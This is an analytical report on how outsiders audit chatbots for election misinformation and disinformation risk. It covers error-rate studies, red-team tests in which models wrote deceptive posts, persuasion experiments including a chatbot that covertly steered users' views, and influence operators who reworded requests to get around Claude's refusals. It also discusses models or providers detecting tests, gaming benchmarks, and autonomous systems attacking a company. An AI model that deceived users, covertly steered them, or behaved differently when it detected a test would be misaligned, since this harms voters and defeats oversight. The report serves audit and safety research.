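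In a sample of October's answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The rate was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. If the sample was split evenly among the seven products, the other four averaged about 7%. Across all seven, 5.9% of answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Gardner concludes that the choice of product matters more than the choice of question. An average across products can differ a lot from the average voter's experience, because far more people use some products than others.

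Other auditors have picked questions that chatbots were more likely to get wrong. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested answers to election questions for accuracy, sourcing and gaps between languages. It collected 400 answers from each of six models, with prompts tailored to ten states. ISD chose those states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were still in dispute. That is a good way to find dangerous errors, but error rates from those states would probably be higher than the rate for the country as a whole.

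### The developer interface and the app

In November 2026, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that Anthropic had objected to how the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested Claude. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

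A developer interface, or API, lets a programmer's software send questions directly to a model. Auditors like it because typing, say, 150,000 questions into a chat window would be impractical. But an app can come with web search, filters and notices that point to official information, which programmers using the API often have to switch on or build themselves.

In mid-October, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude official voting information from a database run by the nonpartisan group Democracy Works, as The News International (2026) reported in *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms*. An API test could miss a feature like this, and a test from the first week of October would have missed it on any interface.

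Meta made a stronger version of Anthropic's objection in 2024. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a test in which Meta's Llama 2 model, reached through a developer interface, answered that Californians could vote by text message, which no US state allows. Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the testers had not used its consumer product. "Meaningless" is too strong, since other companies build products on these models and their users may see such answers. But Meta was right that the test couldn't show what answers voters got from its own chatbot.

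The non-profit's reply to Anthropic is the right kind of evidence, but its strength depends on how many answers the non-profit compared. If an auditor checked 100 answers from each interface and found a third wrong on each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 percentage points. The app's safeguards could then be preventing a third of Claude's errors without the auditor detecting it. A better test would put the same questions to both interfaces on the same day. The auditor could then look for any effect of the safeguards in the questions that only one interface got wrong.

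### European elections and the language gap

In autumn 2023, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about elections in Bavaria, Hesse and Switzerland (AlgorithmWatch, 2023). A third of the answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates and invented controversies about candidates. The chatbot gave evasive answers 40% of the time.

In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) tested when Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini refused to answer questions in ten languages about the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They distinguish "passive" moderation, which the provider trains into the model, from "active" moderation, a separate layer that blocks the answer and displays a stock refusal. The code of Copilot's web page suggested that Microsoft had added such a layer for election questions in May 2024. An auditor who used only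 an API might never encounter this layer.

The researchers used controlled comparisons. They changed one element of a prompt, for example from "EU election" to "US election", ran each version several times, and checked whether the chatbot blocked one version more often. For manual tests, they recommend opening a fresh private browser window for each prompt. For large tests, software submits every prompt with the same browser settings, and the researchers used a Dutch internet address where they could. These conditions need to stay constant because a chatbot may treat users in different countries differently.

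Stanusch and colleagues found major inconsistencies in how chatbots moderate answers across languages. Equivalent questions should be treated the same in every language, so this is good evidence that the safeguards work unevenly. The finding doesn't show whether the answers that weren't blocked were true.

In the US midterm test, researchers found a similar gap when they also asked some of their questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. Of the Spanish responses about voting, 32% were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in the Spanish responses led to a page in Spanish.

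Wrong answers also seem to be more common outside English. Democracy Reporting International's *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025), a review of the group's monitoring of EU elections between 2023 and 2025, reports significantly higher error rates in other languages. A voter who doesn't use English may therefore be more likely to get no answer and more likely to get a wrong one, although these findings come from different tests and products.

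Audits can lead companies to improve their chatbots. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* says that the group's research before the 2024 German state elections substantially improved Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German, though this is the group's own assessment. It also says that barriers to data access greatly restricted its work on other chatbots, so the chatbot that was easiest to study got the most scrutiny.

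### How much depends on the graders

In May 2026 the company Forum AI published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on more than 3,100 news questions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed when the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources. The failure rate therefore depends on which problems are counted, and other audits have similar gaps between their narrow and broad measures.

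| Test | Narrower measure of failure | Broader measure of failure |
|---|---|---|
| EBU, all answers | 20% (significant accuracy issue) | 45% (any significant issue), or 81% (any issue at all) |
| Forum AI, election answers | Nearly 36% (factual error) | 90% (accuracy, bias or sources) |
| Gardner, October sample, all questions | 5.1% (clear factual error) | 10.9% (clear error or misleading claim) |

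The rows cannot be compared because each test used different questions and products. Within each row, widening the definition of failure at least doubled the rate.

Omissions are a particular problem. The States United Democracy Center, an American group that works with state election officials, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI for its *AI and Elections* (2026). The news site CyberScoop reports that the error rate fell to zero for both in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. Yet when the researchers asked ChatGPT who was running in the primaries for governor, 88.9% of its lists were incomplete. Such a list can leave out a voter's preferred candidate even if every name on it is correct. The centre also found that the products directed voters to official state election websites less than half the time.

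Even with a fixed definition, graders have to decide how serious a fault is. Any competent grader would fail ChatGPT for telling a user in May 2025 that Francis was still pope. Its statement that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience" is harder to grade. The source had suggested that he lacked "preparation". The Spanish broadcaster RTVE considered the difference a very relevant nuance, but another newsroom might have let it pass.

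Auditors can measure this kind of disagreement by having two people grade the same answers separately. Raw agreement is misleading because two people grading at random would sometimes agree. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two graders each fail 45% of answers and agree on 80% of them, they would agree on about 50% by chance, so kappa is about 0.6. That would be enough to show that chatbots have a substantial problem, but a ranking of two chatbots a few points apart would be unreliable.

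### Errors, deception and lost votes

These error rates don't measure disinformation, because a wrong answer alone rarely shows whether anyone meant to deceive. Three assistants named Francis as pope weeks after his death, probably because their information was out of date, and one of them gave the date of his death in the same answer. A wrong polling date usually has a similarly ordinary explanation.

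On October 20, 2026, during the midterm campaign, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been fabricating survey data. The researchers in the US midterm test then searched the chatbot answers they had already collected. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that 869 of these answers quoted a Wedgewood poll, across 15 of the 63 races. Copilot accounted for 298 of them, ChatGPT for 258 and Gemini for only 13.

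The chatbots had picked up the numbers from poll aggregators, and none of the collected answers cited Wedgewood's own site. The polls were disinformation when Wedgewood published them, but the aggregators and chatbots passed them on without intent to deceive. An auditor who graded those answers on October 19 would probably have marked the figures correct, because they matched the polling tables that journalists use. The fraud came to light because one aggregator examined Wedgewood's raw data and asked the firm about it.

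The origin of an error often makes no difference to a voter. Someone who misses a registration deadline loses their vote whether the wrong date came from a foreign agency or an old web page, and a correction after election day doesn't help them. The DSA's duty to assess risks to elections also covers unintended harm.

The timing of people's questions makes these errors more harmful. In one week before mid-October 2026, about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). An error on that day reaches about ten times as large a share of conversations, and users have only hours to find out it is wrong.

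Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. But requests for help comparing options or choosing how to vote were far more common for judicial races and ballot measures. Those contests usually get little press coverage, so chatbots have fewer good sources to draw on. Innovating for the Public Good tested chatbots on close races for Congress and governor, which get far more coverage, so its error rates may understate how often chatbots are wrong in the contests where voters rely on them most.

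## Can outsiders measure whether a model would help someone spread disinformation?

Auditors can pose as propagandists, ask a model for deceptive material and count how often it complies. Other researchers run experiments to see whether talking to a model changes people's opinions. Both methods have produced alarming numbers, but neither measures how many people a real campaign would reach.

### Testing by simulated misuse

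Red-teaming means testing a system by imitating people who want to misuse it. Testers have mostly done this in English, and translated prompts miss local disputes. The automated method in *Anecdoctoring* avoids this problem by starting from local fact-checks.

The researchers, some of them at Microsoft, collected 9,815 fact-checks from 2022 to 2024, covering the United States in English and Spanish and India in English and Hindi. They sorted the claims by meaning into 501 groups, filtering out isolated rumours. A language model then mapped the people, places and things in each group and the links between them. One map, drawn from 20 American claims, had the COVID-19 vaccine at its centre, with links to celebrities whose deaths the claims associated with it.

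OpenAI's GPT-4o used each map to write a request for a deceptive social media post. The researchers checked the requests and sent them to four models. GPT-4o then graded the answers from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as compliance.

| Model | English, US | Spanish, US | English, India | Hindi, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 97% | 95% | 98% |
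| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 55% | 86% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 18% | 36% | 39% |

Only the two OpenAI models complied more than 80% of the time everywhere. Meta's Llama models complied less often in Spanish than in English, so safeguards aren't always weakest outside English. Compliance rates also depend on the choice of requests, and so partly on how much effort the tester puts in. GPT-4o complied with 69% of requests based on single claims, 86% of those based on a whole group, and 90% of those based on a map.

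Using a model as the grader worked fairly well. Human reviewers regraded 200 answers. Agreement between them and GPT-4o, measured with a version of kappa for three graders, was 0.96 for the American sample and 0.65 for the Indian one, where one strict reviewer caused most of the disagreement.

A bigger concern is that GPT-4o wrote the requests. This may inflate its own score, because the requests had already got past its safeguards once. The rates stayed fairly stable, however, when a Llama model wrote the requests instead. All four models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the models on sale in late 2026. The code is public, so an outsider could rerun the test on a current model if the provider's terms allow it.

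### What a compliance rate leaves out

A high compliance rate shows that a model's safeguards are weak, but it doesn't show how much the model would help someone spread disinformation. Anyone can write a false post in a minute, and some of the 501 groups were about pyramids and aliens. Someone who gets a refusal can also download an open model and run it offline, where its developer can't update the safeguards.

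Real operators often make requests that a test built from debunked claims would miss, and many of these requests look like ordinary office work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. A French advertising agency had it rewrite genuine news stories with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used it to draft staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia.

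Operators also kept going after a refusal. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the operator in the Central African Republic switched to claims from anonymous sources. Another operator, who was building an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, negotiated milder wording after refusals. An auditor who sends each request once would score these refusals as passes. A more realistic test would give the tester several attempts at the same goal and include harmless-looking steps.

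### Can a model change people's minds?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on this question. The research team includes staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

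The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, and xAI's Grok 3 moved it by 9.1. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by roughly 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation with the same model. Most propaganda consists of posts and articles, so the figure for messages is more relevant to many campaigns.

Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Extra training for persuasion added more. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade best, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Strict safeguards on the leading commercial models would not stop someone from training an open model this way.

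A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models with skilled persuaders. The models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had picked the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

An auditor who measures only how a model changes people's opinions can't use the results to predict what they will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with a model raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most.

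### Persuasiveness and accuracy

These experiments mostly concerned policy opinions, and the researchers generally did not tell the models to lie. They are relevant to disinformation because the models still made many false claims. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive instruction was to supply facts and evidence, but it also made the models less accurate. With this instruction, fact-checking software rated 62% of GPT-4o's claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

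The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of claims does seem to matter. In the 2026 study, the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the number fell to about 12, and the models only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The messages were also shorter and slower, so this doesn't prove that the number of claims was the cause.

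Lying doesn't make a persuader more convincing, but this is not very reassuring because people don't seem to notice the lies. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A propagandist can therefore use a model that is careless with facts without losing the audience's trust. The same persuasive ability can also correct false beliefs, and in nine trials conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

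### From paid surveys to ordinary use

The participants in these experiments were paid, and a typical conversation in the 2026 study lasted 14 minutes. A propagandist has to find people willing to talk for that long. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a campaign held such conversations with 1% of voters, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points months later.

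*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary conditions. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal version and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

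| | Shift on the opinion scale, in standard deviations | Shift in support on a yes/no measure |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, since its 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

The small effect is unlikely to be due to weak models. The chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and both were highly persuasive in a separate test with open conversations. Claude Sonnet models had also tended to be more persuasive than their rivals in Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026).

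This is partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. But even people who did receive the argument moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, so passing remarks also seem much weaker than a real discussion.

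The experiment imitated a company that secretly steers its own users. Someone with only a ChatGPT account can't do that and must find an audience elsewhere. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside audits could help against such a company, because hidden persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers. An auditor could give a chatbot the same prompts every month and look for new political content, but the prompts would have to cover subjects where such content could come up.

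Suspicion may also limit persuasion. Users of the altered chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. In a more direct test on 2,144 Americans, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that warnings about ChatGPT's political bias made it less persuasive. Research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that labelling a message as AI-generated is not enough to reduce its persuasiveness.

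### What providers can see

Providers' reports on operations they have shut down offer some evidence about real campaigns. A provider's investigators can read what an operator asked for and then search for the result online. Both Anthropic and OpenAI rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six.

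Most of the content that Anthropic traced drew little or no genuine engagement. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but reached only Category Two. OpenAI found similarly uneven results for a network called Newstop Africa. Its main account on X had 172 followers and never got more than four reposts, although one of its TikTok videos had 63,300 views.

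The widest genuine reach in Anthropic's cases came from state media. The operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because it broadcast daily on an FM radio station. OpenAI gave its highest rating so far, Category Five, to a Russian front in Latin America that it exposed in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. The rating describes the campaign's spread, to which ChatGPT may have contributed little.

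These reports are a biased sample because they leave out operations the provider never noticed, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases. Anthropic also cannot see from its own records what happens once an operation goes live. Operators rarely rely on one tool, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), so one company's records show only part of a campaign. Outsiders can sometimes supply the missing part. Anthropic found the Central African operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

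To measure a campaign's effect, researchers would need the provider's account logs, which most outsiders cannot get, to identify what the model wrote. They would also need data from social platforms to count the real people who saw it, and would then have to compare those people's beliefs with those of similar people who had not.

### Does cheap content change anything?

Sceptics think disinformation campaigns struggle to get attention, and that a model which produces more text doesn't solve that problem. Felix Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to have much influence on election results in the near future. The French agency's thousands of unread articles support this view.

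A model can help operators who already have an audience but lack staff. Anthropic describes Russian state-media workers who used Claude as a sub-editor and produced far more than they could have managed alone. Their outlets already had readers and listeners, so the extra output could reach people. AI can also take over work that used to need a person for each target. In one operation, operators cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. Such conversations can do serious harm without reaching a large audience.

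Even articles that nobody reads directly can reach people through chatbots. Guerra and colleagues showed that one planted page can turn up in chatbots' answers when nobody else has written about the topic, and the French agency designed its articles to improve its sites' search rankings. A count of human visitors would not include people reached this way.

The sceptics seem right that a model's ability to write propaganda is poor evidence that it will swing an election. Velez and colleagues add that even effects as small as those they measured could matter in a close election. Simon worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions, which experiments that track one policy opinion for a few months could easily miss.

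## What does an auditor need to see beyond the answers?

Most of the tests described so far relied on the chatbots' answers alone. Answers can show that a chatbot repeats falsehoods or cites propaganda, but they rarely show why, how many users it affects or whether the company knew. In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Hartmann and colleagues agreed and added that outside auditors need access to things like the model and its training data.

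When auditing for disinformation risk, an auditor may learn more from a chatbot's search logs and the rules it uses to rank sources than from the model itself.

### Did an update make a chatbot cite more propaganda?

Suppose a provider updates its chatbot on 1 September, and an auditor suspects that it now cites Russian state outlets more often. The table lists six levels of access and what each could add.

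| What the auditor can see | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Answers only | Whether citations rose |
| Fixed model versions, with high query limits | Whether the new model caused the rise |
| Real conversations and search logs | How many users it affected, and whether it began in the search results |
| Instructions, filters and source-ranking rules | Which change to the service caused it |
| Internal test results | Whether the provider knew |
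| The model's weights | Whether the model itself favours certain sources |

An auditor who sees only the answers can repeat an August test in September. Suppose 54 of 300 answers (18%) cited Russian state sources in August, about the share the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found in 2025, and 75 of 300 (25%) did in September. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 0.4 to 13.6 percentage points, so citations probably rose, but perhaps by very little.

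Even a clear rise wouldn't show that the update caused it, because Russian outlets might have published more in September. The auditor can partly allow for this by asking an unchanged rival chatbot the same questions. If the rival's rate rose from 15% to 20%, changes in the news probably account for about five of the seven points. The remaining two points have a margin of error of plus or minus about nine, so the auditor can't tell from a test of this size whether the update had any effect.

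Fixed versions solve part of this problem. If the provider keeps the August model available, the auditor can put the same questions to the old and new models on the same day. The auditor also needs high query limits, because small changes take large samples to detect. Reliably detecting a rise from 18% to 25% takes about 540 independent answers from each version, and detecting a rise from 18% to 20% takes about 6,000.

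Providers often sell dated versions of a model through their developer interfaces, but this freezes only the model, while the search engine and the web keep changing. An auditor can save the pages the search returned in August and give them to both the old and new models. If both cite the state outlets equally often, the new model probably isn't the cause, and the auditor should examine the search.

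Search logs show which pages the search returned for real questions. If a chatbot cites only pages that its search has returned, its citation rate is the product of two other rates:

P(cited) = P(returned) × P(cited, if returned)

Suppose the August search returned state outlets for 30% of questions, and the model cited them in 60% of those cases, which gives the 18%. The rise to 25% could mean that the search now returns state outlets for 42% of questions, or that the search hasn't changed and the model now cites them 83% of the time when they appear. An auditor can't tell which from the answers alone, and retraining the model would do little good if the search caused the rise.

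Real conversations show how many people the problem reaches. In the institute's test, the citation rate was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for prompts that demanded pro-Russian evidence. If 95% of users' questions were neutral and the rest were like those prompts, the overall rate would be about 12%. If only half were neutral, it would be 17.5%. Conversations also include things most tests leave out, such as follow-up questions and details the chatbot has stored about the user.

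The provider's instructions, filters and ranking rules, with the dates they changed, could show why the chatbot's answers changed. For example, the provider may have started on 1 September to rank recent pages higher so that its chatbot would keep up with the news. That would unintentionally favour sites that republish thousands of articles a day, as the Pravda network does. The auditor could then ask the provider to run the same questions with the rule on and off. This would be much better evidence than comparing August with September, because only the rule would differ.

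An auditor needs to see more than the rules, because a company's description of its own system can be wrong. TikTok, for example, tells users why it recommended a video. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research on accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34% of the videos those accounts received, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos". Hartmann and colleagues note that researchers sometimes get access only to a system's documentation, which wouldn't let them catch an error like this.

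Internal test results can show whether the provider anticipated the problem. Companies often try a change on a random share of users before they release it to everyone. If the provider did this and kept 100,000 relevant answers from each group, an auditor could measure the rise in citations to state outlets to within about 0.4 percentage points. The auditor could count these citations afterwards, even if the provider never had. The provider's own summary would be much weaker evidence, because the provider chooses what goes into it.

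A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. An auditor who has them can run the model without the provider's filters, as often as necessary and without the provider watching. The auditor can also look inside the model for signs that it treats state outlets as reliable. That would help if the new model had absorbed propaganda in training, but tracing the propaganda to its source would also require the training data.

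But if a ranking rule caused the rise, the auditor could study the weights for months and find nothing. Anyone can already download the weights of Meta's Llama models, but they can't tell from them which sources Meta's own chatbot will cite. For this question, an auditor should probably ask for the search logs first and the ranking rules second.

### Why answers alone can mislead

Providers change their services often and don't always announce it. If an unannounced update happens during a test, the results mix answers from two versions of the service. An auditor can look for such updates by asking a small set of questions every day, as Full Fact did for ten weeks. However, chatbots' answers vary even without an update, so this will catch only large changes.

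Chatbots may also answer differently depending on who is asking. A real user's chatbot may draw on the user's location, language and past conversations, while a test account usually has no history. Research cited by Solarova and colleagues found that small choices in social media audits, such as account settings and session length, can change the conclusions. The same is probably true of audits of chatbots that remember their users. An auditor can build up accounts with different histories and ask the same questions from each, but has to guess which histories are typical.

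A provider can also recognise a test, because test questions tend to arrive in bulk, from the same few accounts, and sometimes in wording that the auditor has already published. The provider could then give more careful answers to accounts it knows belong to auditors. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

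Providers can distort an audit without meaning to cheat. After NPR shared its queries with Microsoft, Bing's AI summaries disappeared for those queries. This protects anyone who types the same words, but doesn't show whether Bing now handles similar questions better. A company that licenses NewsGuard's database of false claims could do well in NewsGuard's audit by teaching its chatbot to recognize those claims, but the chatbot might still repeat new ones.

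AI safety researchers have the same difficulty. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game these benchmarks.

An auditor can check for gaming by mixing published questions with new ones of similar difficulty and sending them all from ordinary accounts. If a chatbot's true failure rate were 10% on the published questions and 20% on the new ones, about 200 of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. The auditor can publish the new questions afterwards, as long as the next audit uses different ones.

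Even if nobody at the company notices a test, the model sometimes detects it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, lists it among the limits of testing only a finished model. The group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that its earlier work with OpenAI found that such awareness affects how models behave.

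Evaluation awareness is probably a bigger problem for disinformation audits when they simulate misuse than when they ask ordinary questions. A request from someone pretending to be a propagandist can look artificial, but a question about who shelled a monastery looks the same whoever asks it. An auditor with access to real conversations could find requests from actual propagandists and check whether the model refused them as often as it refused the simulated ones.

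### The costs of deeper access, and how to reduce them

Users tell chatbots about their health, work and politics, and removing their names doesn't reliably hide who they are. An auditor who wants to see real conversations is therefore asking for some of the most sensitive records a company holds.

A remote query lets the auditor learn from these records without seeing them. The auditor writes a program, and the provider runs it on its own computers and returns only totals. In the example, the program could count, for each week and language, the answers that cited any outlet on a list of Russian state media. It could leave out any count below ten so that nobody could identify an individual user.

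With a remote query, the auditor has to trust the provider to run the program on the complete records. The auditor could check this by having a few dozen distinctive conversations with the model from ordinary accounts beforehand and seeing whether the program finds them.

A secure room is better for questions that require a person to read the answers, such as whether the chatbot endorsed a state outlet or warned against it. The auditor reads the records on a locked-down computer, can't copy them, and takes out only notes that someone has checked.

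AI companies already use similar arrangements for safety evaluators. Anthropic has supplied visiting evaluators with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI is providing on-site devices to Transluce, a non-profit research lab, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But a provider that owns the room and the computers may be able to see what the auditor looks up, which would help the provider prepare for the next test.

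Source-ranking rules are a trade secret, and publishing them could also help propagandists design pages that a chatbot would rank highly. An auditor might therefore have to publish its findings without disclosing the rules. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says that the company does not publish all the information behind its safety decisions because some of it would be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

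Auditors need their own rules for keeping secrets. METR (2026) describes a policy that sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Every outside group with access also gives attackers another target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but considers both incidents near-misses.

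A newsroom or a small campaign group would probably find it harder to protect data from theft than a specialist evaluator such as METR. That is a good reason not to send such groups a copy of a model's weights, but they could still receive weekly citation counts, which would be of little use to a thief.

### The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have let in

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same. Public concern about AI had grown after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that outside tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

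Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving this access to a six-member team from METR. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions. It can still require the team to redact certain sensitive information.

METR had been in a weaker position when it produced *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

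An auditor may be allowed to publish its conclusion but not the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about which one is right.

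OpenAI's agreements are narrower. It announced pilots with four organisations on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and Transluce have published their own terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the work by METR and by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Main terms |
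|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one very large training run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

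Transluce can ask for more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends, and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. In return, Transluce can report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

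Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI restrict what it can learn from conversations with employees. It may publish something based on what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can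 ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, since publishing it early would help attackers. But if an auditor found that a chatbot was giving voters the wrong election date, a delay of even a few weeks could make the warning useless.

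### Does any of these agreements cover disinformation?

None of these five assessments has disinformation as its stated subject. METR's work concerns loss of control, and *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides that topic into misaligned behaviour, the safeguards against it and the speed-up of AI research. The pilots at OpenAI concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of this work requires anyone to examine which sources ChatGPT cites in its answers to the public.

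OpenAI's earlier outside tests were similar. The examples it gives for GPT-5 include working autonomously for long periods, scheming, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. They also include deception, but here that means a model misleading its overseers rather than a person using one to mislead the public.

Transluce's pilot comes closest, because it will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect manipulation by the company's models. Such tests might help catch a chatbot that secretly steers its users' opinions, like the one Velez and colleagues built. They would not help much in the example of Russian state outlets, where the model may be behaving as its developers intended.

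Other agreements might cover disinformation. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Companies can sign agreements without announcing them.

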